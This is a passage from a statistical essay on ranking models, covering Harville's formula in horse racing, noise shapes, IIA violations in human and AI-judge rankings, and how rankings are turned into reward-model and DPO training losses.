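| Trifecta, Meadowlands | 120 | −711.50 | −699.83 | −699.68 |
| Quinella, Hong Kong | about 4,150 | −13619.28 | −13589.55 | −13586.95 |
| Trifecta, Hong Kong | 1,809 | −10747.98 | −10667.25 | −10667.80 |

The normal model beats Harville's in every row, and the discount model does as well as the normal. In the Hong Kong trifectas, the normal model's log-likelihood is 80.7 higher than Harville's in total, or 0.045 per race, so it gave the actual first three a probability about 4.6% higher on a geometric average. That gain is modest for a single race, but over 1,809 races it is far too large to be luck.

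The advantage in the quinellas is only about 0.7% per race. Harville's formula overestimates a favourite's chance of coming second behind a longshot and underestimates a longshot's chance of coming second behind a favourite. A quinella's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders, so the errors partly cancel. A test that ignores the order of the first two horses will therefore make the formula look better than it is.

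Japan is the exception, because the normal model does worse there than Harville's, and a model with gamma-distributed times (shape parameter r = 4) does better than either. The table gives the log-likelihood for the first three places and the discount exponents that best approximate each noise distribution.

| Noise shape | Exponent for second | Exponent for third | Log-likelihood, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
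| Exponential (Harville) | 1 | 1 | −8977.57 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −8954.57 |
| Gamma, shape 4 | 0.88 | 0.81 | −8950.35 |
| Gamma, shape 8 | 0.85 | 0.76 | −8953.44 |
| Normal (Henery) | 0.76 | 0.62 | −8986.88 |

Harville's formula is off in the usual direction in Japan too, but by less, and the normal model overcorrects it. A forecaster who applied Hong Kong's exponents of 0.76 and 0.62 in Japan would have done worse than one who made no correction. In Hong Kong and at the Meadowlands, by contrast, the normal model also beat every gamma shape that Lo and Bacon-Shone tried, although in Hong Kong its lead over a gamma shape of 10 was less than 2.

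Betting bias doesn't explain the difference between tracks. These tests use raw shares of the win pool, which understate favourites' chances both at the Meadowlands (a power of 1.12) and in Japan (1.07). At the Meadowlands, an exponent of 0.76 applied to raw shares is equivalent to 0.76 / 1.12 = 0.68 applied to the true win probabilities. The same adjustment turns Japan's 0.88 into 0.83, so the gap between the tracks grows slightly. The correction therefore seems to vary from place to place, and a forecaster should estimate it from local results, as Lo and Bacon-Shone recommend.

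Pav's free software package *ohenery* now makes it easy to estimate the exponents directly. Pav uses it to fit three weeks of thoroughbred and harness results from tracks around the world, and estimates exponents of 0.71 for second place and 0.53 for third. With standard errors of about 0.02, both are more than 13 standard errors below Harville's value of 1. The fit also adjusts for betting bias separately for longshots, horses with more than half of the win pool, and the rest, so the bias is unlikely to explain the low exponents. Pav's estimates lie between Lo and Bacon-Shone's values and the 0.60 and 0.38 from Flamboro Downs. Outside Japan, the fitted exponents tend to be lower than the normal model implies, which fits Ali's finding that assuming normally distributed times removes only part of the error.

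The shape of the noise also matters in other sports. Baker fitted several models to 279 major golf tournaments with 822 players. A model with normally distributed scores fit better than the Plackett-Luce model, and one using a relative of the gamma distribution fit better still. In women's Grand Slam tennis, where every contest has two players, normal noise again fit better than the Bradley-Terry model, with a log-likelihood gain of 65.5 over 85,132 sets. By Baker's rough calculation, that gain raises the probability given to the actual winner of a set by only 0.0004 on average. So even a very large number of pairwise results gives little sign that the noise shape is wrong.

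### Luck that horses share

The running-time models also assume that the horses' times are independent, which is false. But a condition that affects all the horses equally, such as a muddy track, cancels out and can't cause the error. Lo and Bacon-Shone (2008) point out that if every pair of horses' times has the same correlation, the normal model gives the same forecasts as it would if the times were independent.

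To see why, let the correlation be ρ and write each horse's time as

T_i = θ_i + √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × V_i

where U is luck that all the horses share and V_i is horse i's own luck. Both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. U cancels, which leaves a race with independent times and a smaller spread. The forecaster doesn't know the mean times in advance and fits them to the win probabilities, and with a smaller spread, the fitted gaps between the means shrink in the same proportion. Every finishing order keeps its probability.

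Correlation can change the forecast only if it is uneven, so that some horses share more luck than others. Lo and Bacon-Shone tested a model in which the correlation is higher between stronger horses. They fitted it to the first five finishers in 400 eight-horse races in Hong Kong, and it improved on the independent model with a p-value of 0.06. A more flexible version with one extra parameter had a p-value of 0.18. Letting weaker horses have more variable times also gave 0.06, but this is hardly separate evidence, because the two changes are equivalent in their approximation.

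A p-value of 0.06 here corresponds to a gain in log-likelihood of about 1.8, or 0.004 per race. Replacing exponential times with normal ones gained ten times as much per race in the Hong Kong trifectas, even though those results cover only three places. The shape of the noise therefore looks like the main cause of the formula's failure. Still, 400 races is a small sample, and the test covers only correlation that rises with ability. It would probably miss the correlation between two front-runners that tire each other out, since they need not be the best horses in the race.

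### A contest where the error runs the other way

In some contests, unlike horse races, strong competitors come second more often than Harville's formula predicts. *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM* (Diaconis and Ethier, 2020) gives an example from tournament poker. When three players are left, they sometimes agree to stop and divide the prize money. To do this fairly, they need each player's chance of finishing first, second and third. The usual method, the independent chip model, treats each player's share of the chips as their chance of winning and then applies Harville's formula.

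Diaconis and Ethier compared this with a simple model of the game. In each round, two players chosen at random toss a fair coin, and the loser gives the winner one chip. A player with no chips is out. A player's chance of winning the game is exactly their share of the chips, so the inputs to Harville's formula are correct and any error comes from the formula.

They applied both methods to the last three players in the 2019 World Series of Poker Main Event, measuring the players' holdings in units of 400,000 chips. The leader had 817 units, and the others had 301 and 169. The leader can finish second behind either of them, so Harville's formula gives

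(301/1287) × (817/986) + (169/1287) × (817/1118) = 0.290

In the coin-tossing model, the probability is 0.208 + 0.106 = 0.314. The formula also overestimates the leader's chance of finishing third, giving 0.075 when it should be 0.051.

The direction of the error reverses because a large stack takes a long time to lose. A leader who starts losing still has chips to spare, and one of the others will probably go broke first. In a horse race, a favourite that fails to win has already lost time, and its ability gives it no comparable reserve. To match the coin-tossing probabilities, a forecaster would have to raise the chip shares to powers between 1.16 and 1.44, so discounting them with a power below one would make the forecast worse. The error can also be very large. If two players have one chip each and the third has 298, Harville's formula makes the leader 66 times as likely to go out first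 as the coin-tossing model does.

In the 2019 case, the choice of model only slightly changes the division of the prize money. Harville's formula would give the player with the fewest chips about $54,000 more, on a share of $5.3 million. Real players can also bet much more than one chip at a time, and a leader who bets everything can lose most of the stack in one hand. Diaconis and Ethier suggest checking the models against tournament records, and would not be surprised if all of them proved inadequate. Their example is therefore better evidence about the formula than about poker. A forecaster can't know which way to correct the formula without knowing how the contest determines the lower places.

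### Removing the worst competitor first

Harville's formula fills the places from first to last. Powell, in *Generalizing the Elo rating system for multiplayer games and races*, argues that most sports should be modelled in the opposite order. In Powell's version, each competitor i makes serious errors at a constant rate λ_i. The first to make one takes last place, the next takes second-last, and so on until only the winner is left. The chance that i is the next to go out is λ_i divided by the sum of the rates of all competitors still in the contest. This is the Plackett-Luce model applied to the ranking in reverse.

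Exponential times suit this version better because a racing car can crash or break down on almost any lap, whereas a horse's chance of finishing changes as it runs.

With two competitors, the worst-first and best-first versions both reduce to the Bradley-Terry model, so head-to-head results can't distinguish them. With three, the versions disagree. Suppose the error rates are 1, 2 and 4. The strongest competitor goes out first with probability 1/7, or 0.143, and so comes last. To find its chance of winning, subtract its chances of failing before each rival and add back its chance of failing before both:

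1 − 1/3 − 1/5 + 1/7 = 0.610

That leaves the strongest competitor a 0.248 chance of coming second. The other two competitors win with probabilities of 0.286 and 0.105. From these three win probabilities, Harville's formula would give the strongest a 0.315 chance of coming second. So if competitors drop out from the bottom, the formula gives the strongest much too high a chance of second place, which is the same direction of error that racing researchers have found.

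Poker players are also eliminated from last place upward, but the error has the opposite sign in poker, so the order of elimination alone doesn't determine the sign. A strong competitor can fail suddenly at any time in Powell's model, whereas the chip leader in the coin-tossing model can only lose chips one at a time.

Powell tested the two versions on 873 Formula One races from 1970 to 2021, using each to update the drivers' ratings after every race and predict the next winner. The worst-first version gave the actual winner a higher probability in 76.3% of races, and its log-likelihood was 592 higher. The median probability it gave the winner was 0.155, compared with 0.048 for the best-first version.

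The ratings differ because the two versions weight results differently. If the drivers start with equal ratings, a worst-first update rewards first place over second about 19 times as much as 19th over 20th. A best-first update does the reverse, so a breakdown greatly lowers a good driver's rating. However, the test probably exaggerates the advantage of the worst-first model. In a race of about 20 cars, equal chances would give the winner a probability of about 0.05, so the best-first ratings were typically no better than guessing. Powell also used the same fixed step size for both versions instead of tuning it for each. The test is good evidence that the direction of a Plackett-Luce model matters when inferring ability from full rankings, but it scored only predictions of winners, not of second place, and included no horse races.

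### Whether better forecasts earned more

A better fit is worth money to a bettor only if it changes which bets look profitable. *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* replaced Harville's formula with the discount model in Hausch, Ziemba and Rubinstein's place and show betting system. With American and Hong Kong data, the change raised profits and lowered risk. With Japanese data, profits hardly changed, which is consistent with the likelihoods, since they indicate that Harville's formula needs a much smaller correction in Japan.

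The study gave its simulated bettor an important advantage by using the final betting totals and assuming that computing cost nothing. A real bettor has to act before the pools close, and later bets can remove a bargain. Both versions of the system benefit from these assumptions, so they affect the comparison between the versions less than they affect the size of the profits.

*Pricing Exotic Racetrack Wagers* (Hausch, Lo and Ziemba, 2008; first published in 1994) found the opposite for bets on combinations of finishers. Lo and Bacon-Shone report that Harville's formula did slightly better than the normal model in that study, but the data set was small and covered one type of bet. Such bets seldom win and pay a lot when they do, so a few results can put the less accurate model ahead. The likelihood comparisons are a much more reliable guide to which formula is right because they use every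 race, including those where neither model would have led to a bet.

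## Whether human and AI rankings break the same assumptions

Ability predicts second and third place in a race less well than Harville's formula implies. Surveys that ask people to rank products have shown the same pattern since the early 1980s. Economists first blamed the respondents, arguing that ranking a long list is tiring and that people are less sure about options they don't much like. A later explanation, that the formula assumes the wrong shape for the noise, fits the races best. A developer training a reward model on rankings might reasonably discard the lower places if raters are careless about them, but if the noise assumption is wrong, the data are sound and the formula needs to change.

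### Weaker signals at the lower ranks

Economists call the Plackett-Luce model the rank-ordered logit. According to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, marketing researchers, including Chapman and Staelin in 1982, called it the exploded logit. That name refers to splitting a ranking into a series of choices. A respondent who ranks four options therefore supplies three observations instead of one, which makes the estimates more precise.

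Survey options usually have measurable attributes, such as price. The analyst estimates a coefficient for each attribute, and the coefficients determine every option's score. If the Plackett-Luce model is right, the coefficients should be about the same whether the analyst uses only first choices or the full rankings. Starting with Chapman and Staelin, several studies found that the coefficients differed. To check how many ranks are safe to use, an analyst can add them one at a time. At each step, a likelihood-ratio test shows whether the model fits significantly better when each rank has its own coefficients than when all ranks share the same ones. If it does, analysts usually conclude that the lower ranks are unreliable.

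Hausman and Ruud observed in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (1987) that the coefficients often shrink steadily towards zero as the analyst adds lower ranks. Their model multiplies all the scores at each later stage by a scale factor, σ. Multiplying a score by σ is the same as raising the option's weight to the power σ, so their model is the discount model that Lo and Bacon-Shone proposed for racing five years later. Racing researchers attribute an exponent below one to the shape of the noise, but survey researchers took it to mean that people are less certain about their lower choices.

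Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1992) let the decision process change from rank to rank. In their data, some coefficients shrank at lower ranks while the constants for particular options sometimes grew, which a single scale factor can't reproduce. Giving each rank its own coefficients also means assuming that respondents treat each place as a new choice, with new noise. If people instead form one impression of each option and then sort the options by those impressions, no noise distribution produces that model.

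In *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012) suggested that some people can rank only part of the list. Their model divides respondents into classes. Someone in class k ranks the best k options according to the Plackett-Luce model and orders the rest at random. The data came from 91 students in Rotterdam who ranked six gaming platforms. A student who could identify only the best two would be equally likely to put the other four in any of 24 orders. The model estimates the size of each class along with the preferences, so it can use the lower ranks of people who seem able to rank them.

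When people fill in their lower ranks at random, the estimates can be badly distorted. Vijfvinkel (2017), in *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data*, simulated groups of 1,000 people ranking four options, of whom 30% could identify only the best, 30% the best two, and 40% the whole order. For one coefficient with a true value of −0.75, the average estimate from the Plackett-Luce model, fitted to the full rankings, was −0.32. The model with classes and an analysis of first choices alone both gave −0.76.

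Random orderings of the lower places can also look just like a discount exponent. Suppose people who can rank those places put B ahead of C 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, but 30% of people order them at random. B then comes ahead of C in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of rankings, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Applying an exponent of 0.65 to the original odds would have the same effect.

### Careful rankers who seem careless

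Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, showed that people who rank with perfect consistency can produce the same symptoms. In their example, each person ranks three options by value without error, and each value is the sum of a shared average and a personal deviation. The averages are 2.22 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, and the deviations are normally distributed with the same variance as the Gumbel noise that the Plackett-Luce model assumes.

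A is the first choice of 68.6% of people, B of 24.7% and C of 6.7%. From these shares, the Plackett-Luce model gives B odds of 0.247 / 0.067 = 3.7 to 1 over C for second place when A comes first. The actual probabilities are 0.483 for the order A-B-C and 0.203 for A-C-B, so the odds are only 2.4 to 1. An analyst would need an exponent of about 0.66 to reduce 3.7 to 2.4, although none of these people find it harder to choose their second option than their first.

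Yan and Yoo then drew 10,000 random samples for each of several noise distributions. With 500 rankers and normal noise, the average estimate of σ for second place was 0.67, and the test rejected equal coefficients in 78% of samples. With Gumbel noise, it rejected them in 5%, the rate expected when the model is right. With only 100 rankers, the test usually missed the problem, rejecting equal coefficients in 20% of samples under normal noise.

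In simulations with five options and three attributes, normally distributed noise gave average scale factors of 0.82 for second place, 0.71 for third and 0.63 for fourth. Researchers had interpreted this kind of steady decline as growing uncertainty. Yan and Yoo also showed that assuming the wrong noise shape can make one coefficient grow while another shrinks, so even the more complicated pattern in Ben-Akiva and colleagues' data could arise without careless respondents.

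The simulations show that assuming the wrong noise shape could explain the survey results, but not that it does, because nobody knows the noise shape in a real survey. Even so, they greatly weaken the original argument, which inferred careless ranking from the falling coefficients alone.

### Separating careless ranking from a wrong noise shape

One way to separate the two explanations is to replace the Gumbel noise with normal noise and see whether the scale factors still fall. Nair, Bhat and colleagues did this for two surveys in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*. The first was the survey Fok and colleagues had used, in which 91 students ranked gaming platforms. With Gumbel noise, the scale factors for second, fourth and fifth place were significantly below one at the 10% level. With normal noise, no scale factor was, and the model fitted the rankings better.

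Nair and colleagues take this as very strong evidence that assuming the wrong noise shape caused the coefficients to shrink. That conclusion seems too strong for a sample of 91 people. The normal-noise estimates still suggested a weaker signal at every lower rank, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

Their second data set had 903 valid observations from a 2002 survey in Hong Kong, in which operators of public light buses ranked four hypothetical buses that differed in fuel, price, range and other attributes. The signal at lower ranks was still significantly weaker under normal noise, but by much less than under Gumbel noise. Nair and colleagues conclude that the operators may have ranked the lower places somewhat less reliably, and that the Plackett-Luce model greatly exaggerates the decline. The remaining decline may not be due to the operators either,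 since race results outside Japan also tend to show lower exponents than normal noise implies, and races have no raters whose fatigue could explain this.

A more direct test would be to ask some people to choose from a smaller set. In Yan and Yoo's example, a researcher could show a new group only B and C. The table compares two explanations that fit the rankings equally well: careful rankers with normal noise, and rankers with Gumbel noise who pay less attention after their first choice.

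| Share preferring B to C | Careful, normal noise | Less careful after first choice, Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| First choices from A, B and C, counting only B and C | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Second place, when A comes first | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| New group choosing between B and C alone | 73.0% | 78.7% |

Only the new group can distinguish the two explanations, because no earlier choice has tired it. With Gumbel noise, IIA holds for a fresh choice, so removing A leaves the odds unchanged. With normal noise, the odds still fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 900 choices between B and C and 2,800 choices from all three.

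Repeated rankings would help identify people who can't rank the whole list. If they put the lower options in random order, that order should change when they rank the same options again. Yan and Yoo's simulated people would give the same ranking both times, because their personal values are fixed. Real respondents may remember their first answer, so the test needs a long enough gap between the two rankings.

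Differences in taste can also look like an inability to rank. In another of Vijfvinkel's simulations, everyone ranked all four options correctly, but people differed in how much they cared about one attribute. The model of Fok and colleagues assigned an average of 40% of them to the class that can't rank anything. A developer who used such a model to filter out bad raters could remove people with unusual preferences.

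In their original paper, Yan and Yoo called for methods that don't depend on the shape of the noise. They developed one in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (2019). With full rankings, it also allows for varying tastes and correlated noise. However, its error falls only with the cube root of the sample size rather than the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as many rankings instead of four.

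### Medals decided by judges

Judged sports lie somewhere between races and ranked responses. Pav fits the discount model to a century of Olympic medals in men's platform diving, where the result depends on judges' scores. The model uses each diver's age and country, and whether the diver represents the host nation. The fitted exponents are 1.01 for second place and 0.97 for third, and Pav concludes that Harville's formula would be enough.

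The data are too sparse for that to mean much. A century of Olympics provides only about two dozen competitions. The standard errors are 0.29 for second place and 0.30 for third, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.45 to 1.56 and 0.39 to 1.55. Both intervals include Harville's value of 1, but also the 0.71 and 0.53 that Pav found for horses.

The diving exponents also depend on how Pav estimates the divers' abilities. When Pav adds penalties that pull the coefficients for age, country and host nation towards zero, the exponents rise to between 1.2 and 2.05. An exponent multiplies the scores at the later stages, so if a penalty makes the scores too small, a larger exponent can restore their effect on second and third place. Race forecasters can estimate each horse's chances fairly well from the win pool, but Pav has to rely heavily on a diver's country.

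### When a third option changes the preference

The models so far give each option a fixed average score and differ in the kind of noise they add. Human choices can also depend on which options people see together, and no kind of noise fully accounts for that.

Suppose raters are evenly split between A, a thorough answer, and B, a brief one. A developer then adds C, a copy of A with an obvious factual error. C is clearly worse than A but harder to compare with B. If 4% of raters choose C, IIA implies that A and B get 48% each. Under the attraction effect, also called asymmetric dominance, C makes A look better, so A's share might rise to 58% while B's falls to 38%.

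The compromise effect favours a middle option. Raters might be evenly split between a 100-word answer and a 300-word one, but prefer the 300-word answer once they also see a 900-word one, because 300 words now looks moderate. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its support from the option it resembles. This would hurt A in the first example, whereas the attraction effect helps it.

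The attraction effect is a more serious problem for reward models than a wrong noise shape. If each option has a score plus noise and people choose the highest total, adding an option can't raise the share of any existing one. This is true for any noise distribution, including correlated noise, and for any mixture of tastes. So if A's share rises from 50% to 58% when C is added, the scores themselves must have changed, and a discount exponent can't fix that. The compromise effect doesn't always imply that the scores changed. If the 300-word answer gains relative to the 100-word answer but neither answer's share rises, a different noise distribution might still explain the result.

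Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, note that many experiments, across many fields, have reported these effects. Most used only three options and compared choices from one pair with choices from all three. They also point out that the known effects often conflict in direction and size, so small experiments are a poor guide to what happens with many options. The experiments give good reason to doubt that IIA holds exactly for human raters, but not to expect one particular error in a ranking of, say, seven responses.

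Rankings may be especially prone to these effects because the options stay in view. When a rater puts A first, A usually remains on the screen while the rater compares B with C. The Plackett-Luce model treats that comparison as though A had been removed. Training on pairs taken from a ranking makes the same assumption, even though a rater who saw only B and C might have ranked them the other way around.

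### Language models as judges

The surveys all used human respondents, but many rankings for reward models now come from AI judges. An AI judge can violate IIA even though its final step has the same mathematical form as Luce's rule. When a language model is asked to name the best of several responses, it computes a number for each possible answer. With standard sampling, it then picks an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of that answer's number, which is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the numbers and taking the highest.

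The model computes its numbers for A and B from the whole prompt, so adding C can change the difference between them, which would violate IIA. An AI judge could therefore show an attraction or compromise effect even though its sampling noise is exactly Gumbel. The same problem arises when the judge writes out a full ranking, best first. It fills the places one at a time, as in the Plackett-Luce model, but the responses it has already placed are still in the prompt and can affect its choice among the rest.

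A developer can rule out these effects by having the judge score each response in a separate prompt, so that C can't affect the scores of A and B. The noise can still have a different shape from the one the ranking model assumes. If the developer ranks the responses by their average scores over several runs, averaging tends to make the noise closer to normal, and Yan and Yoo's example then applies.

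AI judges are also much easier to test than people. A developer can show a judge responses A and B in some runs and A, B and C in others, shuffling the order so that a preference for the first position doesn't distort the result. Each run starts without memory of the previous ones, so earlier answers can't influence later ones, which is the main difficulty with asking people the same question twice.

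### How much data a test needs

Any general test of IIA needs a lot of data if there are many options. Luce roughly estimated that testing a single pair with and without a third option would take thousands of observations. Seshadri and Ugander proved how quickly the requirement grows in the worst case.

Their bound depends on the sets of options the test covers. Four responses form six pairs, four triples and one set of four. The sizes of these sets add up to d = 12 + 12 + 4 = 28. Let δ be the smallest violation the test must detect, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event between the actual choice distribution and the closest distribution that satisfies IIA. Apart from a factor that depends on how the sets overlap, the number of observations must grow at least in proportion to √d / δ². Halving δ therefore quadruples the minimum number of observations.

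Testing every possible subset of n options makes d roughly n × 2^(n−1), and the bound grows exponentially. Going from 10 options to 20 multiplies it by about 23. If the test covers only pairs, the bound grows in proportion to n, so the same increase only doubles it. But a test on pairs would miss an attraction effect, which appears only when a third option is present.

The proof shows why a general test needs so much data. Seshadri and Ugander start with a case where people choose every option in a set equally often. They then make an option slightly more popular in some sets and slightly less popular in others, keeping its total across all the sets the same. The best-fitting scores don't change, so the tester can find the violation only by looking at individual sets. Such changes can be arranged in a huge number of ways, and a general test has to be able to detect any of them.

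Older tests of IIA compare the coefficients estimated with and without one of the options. Seshadri and Ugander describe simulations by Cheng and Long in which such tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even with extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false.

Testing for one particular violation can require much less data. Yan and Yoo suggest that comparing coefficients across ranks works better as a test of IIA than as a test of whether people rank carefully, and in their example it usually detected normally distributed noise with only 500 rankings. A developer looking for attraction effects could choose a few sets of responses where these effects seem likely, and randomly show raters either a pair or the same pair with a third response. Ordinary preference data seldom allow this comparison, because each prompt has its own responses and raters usually see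 them in only one set.

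## How a ranking becomes a training loss, and what a wrong noise shape does to the scores

How much a wrong ranking formula distorts a reward model's scores depends partly on how the developer turns each ranking into a training loss, the quantity the model is trained to minimize.

### Three losses for one ranking

Suppose a rater ranks K responses to the same prompt. Let s_1 be the reward model's current score for the response the rater put first, s_2 for the second, and so on, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) be the logistic function. Developers can choose among three losses:

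Pair loss = the sum of −log σ(s_j − s_k) over every pair in which j ranks above k

List loss = the sum of log[exp(s_j) + ... + exp(s_K)] − s_j over the stages j = 1 to K − 1

Best-of-K loss = log[exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_K)] − s_1

The pair loss comes from rank-breaking, which splits a ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons and applies the Bradley-Terry model to each. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. The list loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. The best-of-K loss keeps only the first stage of that model, the choice of the top response from all K, and ignores the order of the rest. With two responses, all three losses are the same.

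Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same losses without training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the model that tuning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. It gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / beta). Solving for the reward gives

reward = beta × log(tuned probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

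The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from any loss that depends only on score differences. A developer can therefore replace each score with beta times the log ratio and train the language model directly. Rafailov and colleagues give a pair form and a ranking form of this loss. The ranking form is the list loss with this substitution. In their film-review experiment, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts and made all six pairs from each set.

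Pairwise training is still the default in published work. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods as mostly pairwise, with list losses as a recent addition. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports the same convention in robotics, where AI models that can read images supply the preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, covers both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce reward models. The leading labs may train their own models differently.

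A rater's mistakes affect each loss differently. Suppose a reward model correctly scores four responses, A, B, C and D, at 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows each loss for a correct ranking and for three mistaken ones.

| Rater's ranking | Pair loss | List loss | Best-of-4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (correct) | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.44 |
| A, B, D, C (last two swapped) | 2.24 | 2.16 | 0.44 |
| D, A, B, C (worst put first) | 7.24 | 4.16 | 3.44 |
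| B, C, D, A (best put last) | 7.24 | 6.66 | 1.44 |

Mistakenly swapping the last two responses in a ranking adds the difference between their scores, here 1, to both the pair loss and the list loss, because the last stage of the list loss is already a Bradley-Terry comparison between those two responses. If the developer averages the pair loss over the six pairs, the swap adds only a sixth of that to it. The swap adds nothing to the best-of-4 loss, which is the only one of the three that careless ordering of the lower places can't affect.

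The pair loss and the list loss respond differently to larger mistakes. The pair loss rises by 6 whether the worst response is put first or the best response, A, is put last. The list loss rises by 3.0 in the first case and by 5.5 in the second, because A then loses three choices in a row that it was likely to win under the model. Powell's best-first ratings of Formula One drivers had the same asymmetry.

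The best-of-K loss is robust, but it discards most of the data. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) compared it with the list and pair losses on simulated Plackett-Luce rankings of three to six items, drawn from a pool of 200. The average standard error of a score was 0.124 with the list loss, 0.131 with the pair loss and 0.220 with only the winners. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so matching the list loss would take about 12% more rankings with pairs and about three times as many with only the winners.

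*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) reached a similar conclusion about a different task, in which a learner picks sets of options to test and tries to find one that is close to the best. If the learner sees only the winner of each set, larger sets are no better than pairs, apart from constant factors, because the added competition for first place offsets the benefit of testing more options at once. Seeing the top m places in order can reduce the number of tests by a factor of about m.

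### When splitting a ranking into pairs recovers the scores

An estimation method is consistent if its estimates converge to the true scores as the data grow. Zhu and colleagues proved that the pair loss and the list loss are both consistent when raters follow the Plackett-Luce model and the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the text. The list loss has a smaller error in large samples.

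The pair loss works here because any two items in a Plackett-Luce ranking follow Bradley-Terry, as the first section showed. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, since if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Treating them as independent makes the estimates look more precise than they are, but it doesn't shift the scores.

Which pairs the developer keeps also matters. Suppose A, B and C from the race in the first section, with win probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, are three responses that raters rank exactly as Plackett-Luce predicts. The table gives the odds a developer would observe from each choice of pairs.

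| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| First place against each of the others | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Neighbours only (first against second, second against third) | 1.47 | 1.40 | 1.97 |
| Best against worst only | 2.33 | 1.71 | 4.00 |

The first two choices give the true odds. Keeping only neighbouring pairs makes the responses look too similar, because A and C mostly end up side by side when A has done worse than usual or C better. Keeping only the best and worst responses exaggerates the differences. A developer might do this to get clear-cut examples, but the fitted gap between A and C would then be log 4.00 = 1.39 instead of the correct log 2.50 = 0.92.

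Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that comparing only neighbouring places is consistent under Plackett-Luce if and only if all the items are equally good. In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) then worked out exactly which sets of comparisons are consistent. Under Plackett-Luce, a developer who uses a given place must compare it with every place below it. Comparing only the last two places is therefore consistent, although it wastes most of the ranking. With normal noise, or any other symmetric noise with no upper or lower limit, the developer must use all the pairs. Comparing only the best item with the worst is never consistent under any noise distribution without such limits.

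The 2014 result also shows that splitting a ranking into all its pairs doesn't require Plackett-Luce. If each response has a score plus independent noise, the share of rankings that put A above B estimates the true pair probability, whatever the shape of the noise. Only the logistic curve, which converts pair probabilities into score differences, assumes Gumbel noise. A developer who knew that the noise was normal could keep the pairs, replace the logistic curve with the normal one, and recover the true scores. The list loss can't be fixed so simply, because every stage relies on IIA. Neither loss is reliable if seeing C changes how a rater compares A with B, as in the attraction effect.

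### Three responses with normal noise

Harville's formula takes the chances of winning as given, so all of its error falls on the lower places. Training instead fits a reward model's scores to every rank in the data. If the model assumes the wrong noise shape, each stage of the ranking implies different score gaps. Training produces only one set of scores, so it compromises between the stages and spreads the error across them.

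Suppose a good, a middling and a poor response have true scores of 1, 0 and −1, and each judgement adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two judgements has a standard deviation of √2. The good response therefore beats the middling one with probability 0.760 and the poor one with probability 0.921.

As in the first section, the logistic curve is nearly right for such pairs. Their log-odds are 1.15 and 2.46. Under Bradley-Terry, the second would have to be 2.31. The best compromise is a gap of 1.19 between neighbouring scores, which predicts pair probabilities of 0.767 and 0.915, both within 0.7 percentage points of the true values.

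Complete rankings depart further from the model. Integrating over the normal noise gives the probability of each order.

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| Good, middling, poor | 0.536 |
| Good, poor, middling | 0.193 |
| Middling, good, poor | 0.193 |
| Middling, poor, good | 0.031 |
| Poor, good, middling | 0.031 |
| Poor, middling, good | 0.016 |

Each pair of responses now appears in three settings: alone, competing for first place, and competing for second place after the third response has won. In each setting, the log-odds are the score gap that would reproduce the results exactly.

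| Comparison | Gap from the pair alone | Gap from first places | Gap from second places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and middling | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| Middling and poor | 1.15 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| Good and poor | 2.46 | 2.74 | 1.81 |

Under Plackett-Luce, the three figures in each row would be equal, but the gaps for second place are 59% to 66% of those for first place. Race forecasters correct the same decline with a discount exponent. The table also shows a risk in combining datasets. The middling and poor responses need a gap of 1.15 in a set of pairs but 1.56 in a set of best-of-3 choices, so a reward model trained on both would get inconsistent information about the same two responses.

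The next table shows the results of minimizing each loss on an unlimited supply of these rankings. The last two columns give the predictions obtained by putting the fitted scores into the Plackett-Luce formula.

| Loss | Gap, good to middling | Gap, middling to poor | Chance that poor comes first | Chance that middling is second when good is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.066 | 0.767 |
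| List | 1.19 | 1.11 | 0.071 | 0.753 |
| Best of 3 | 1.18 | 1.56 | 0.047 | 0.826 |
| Truth | equal gaps | equal gaps | 0.047 | 0.736 |

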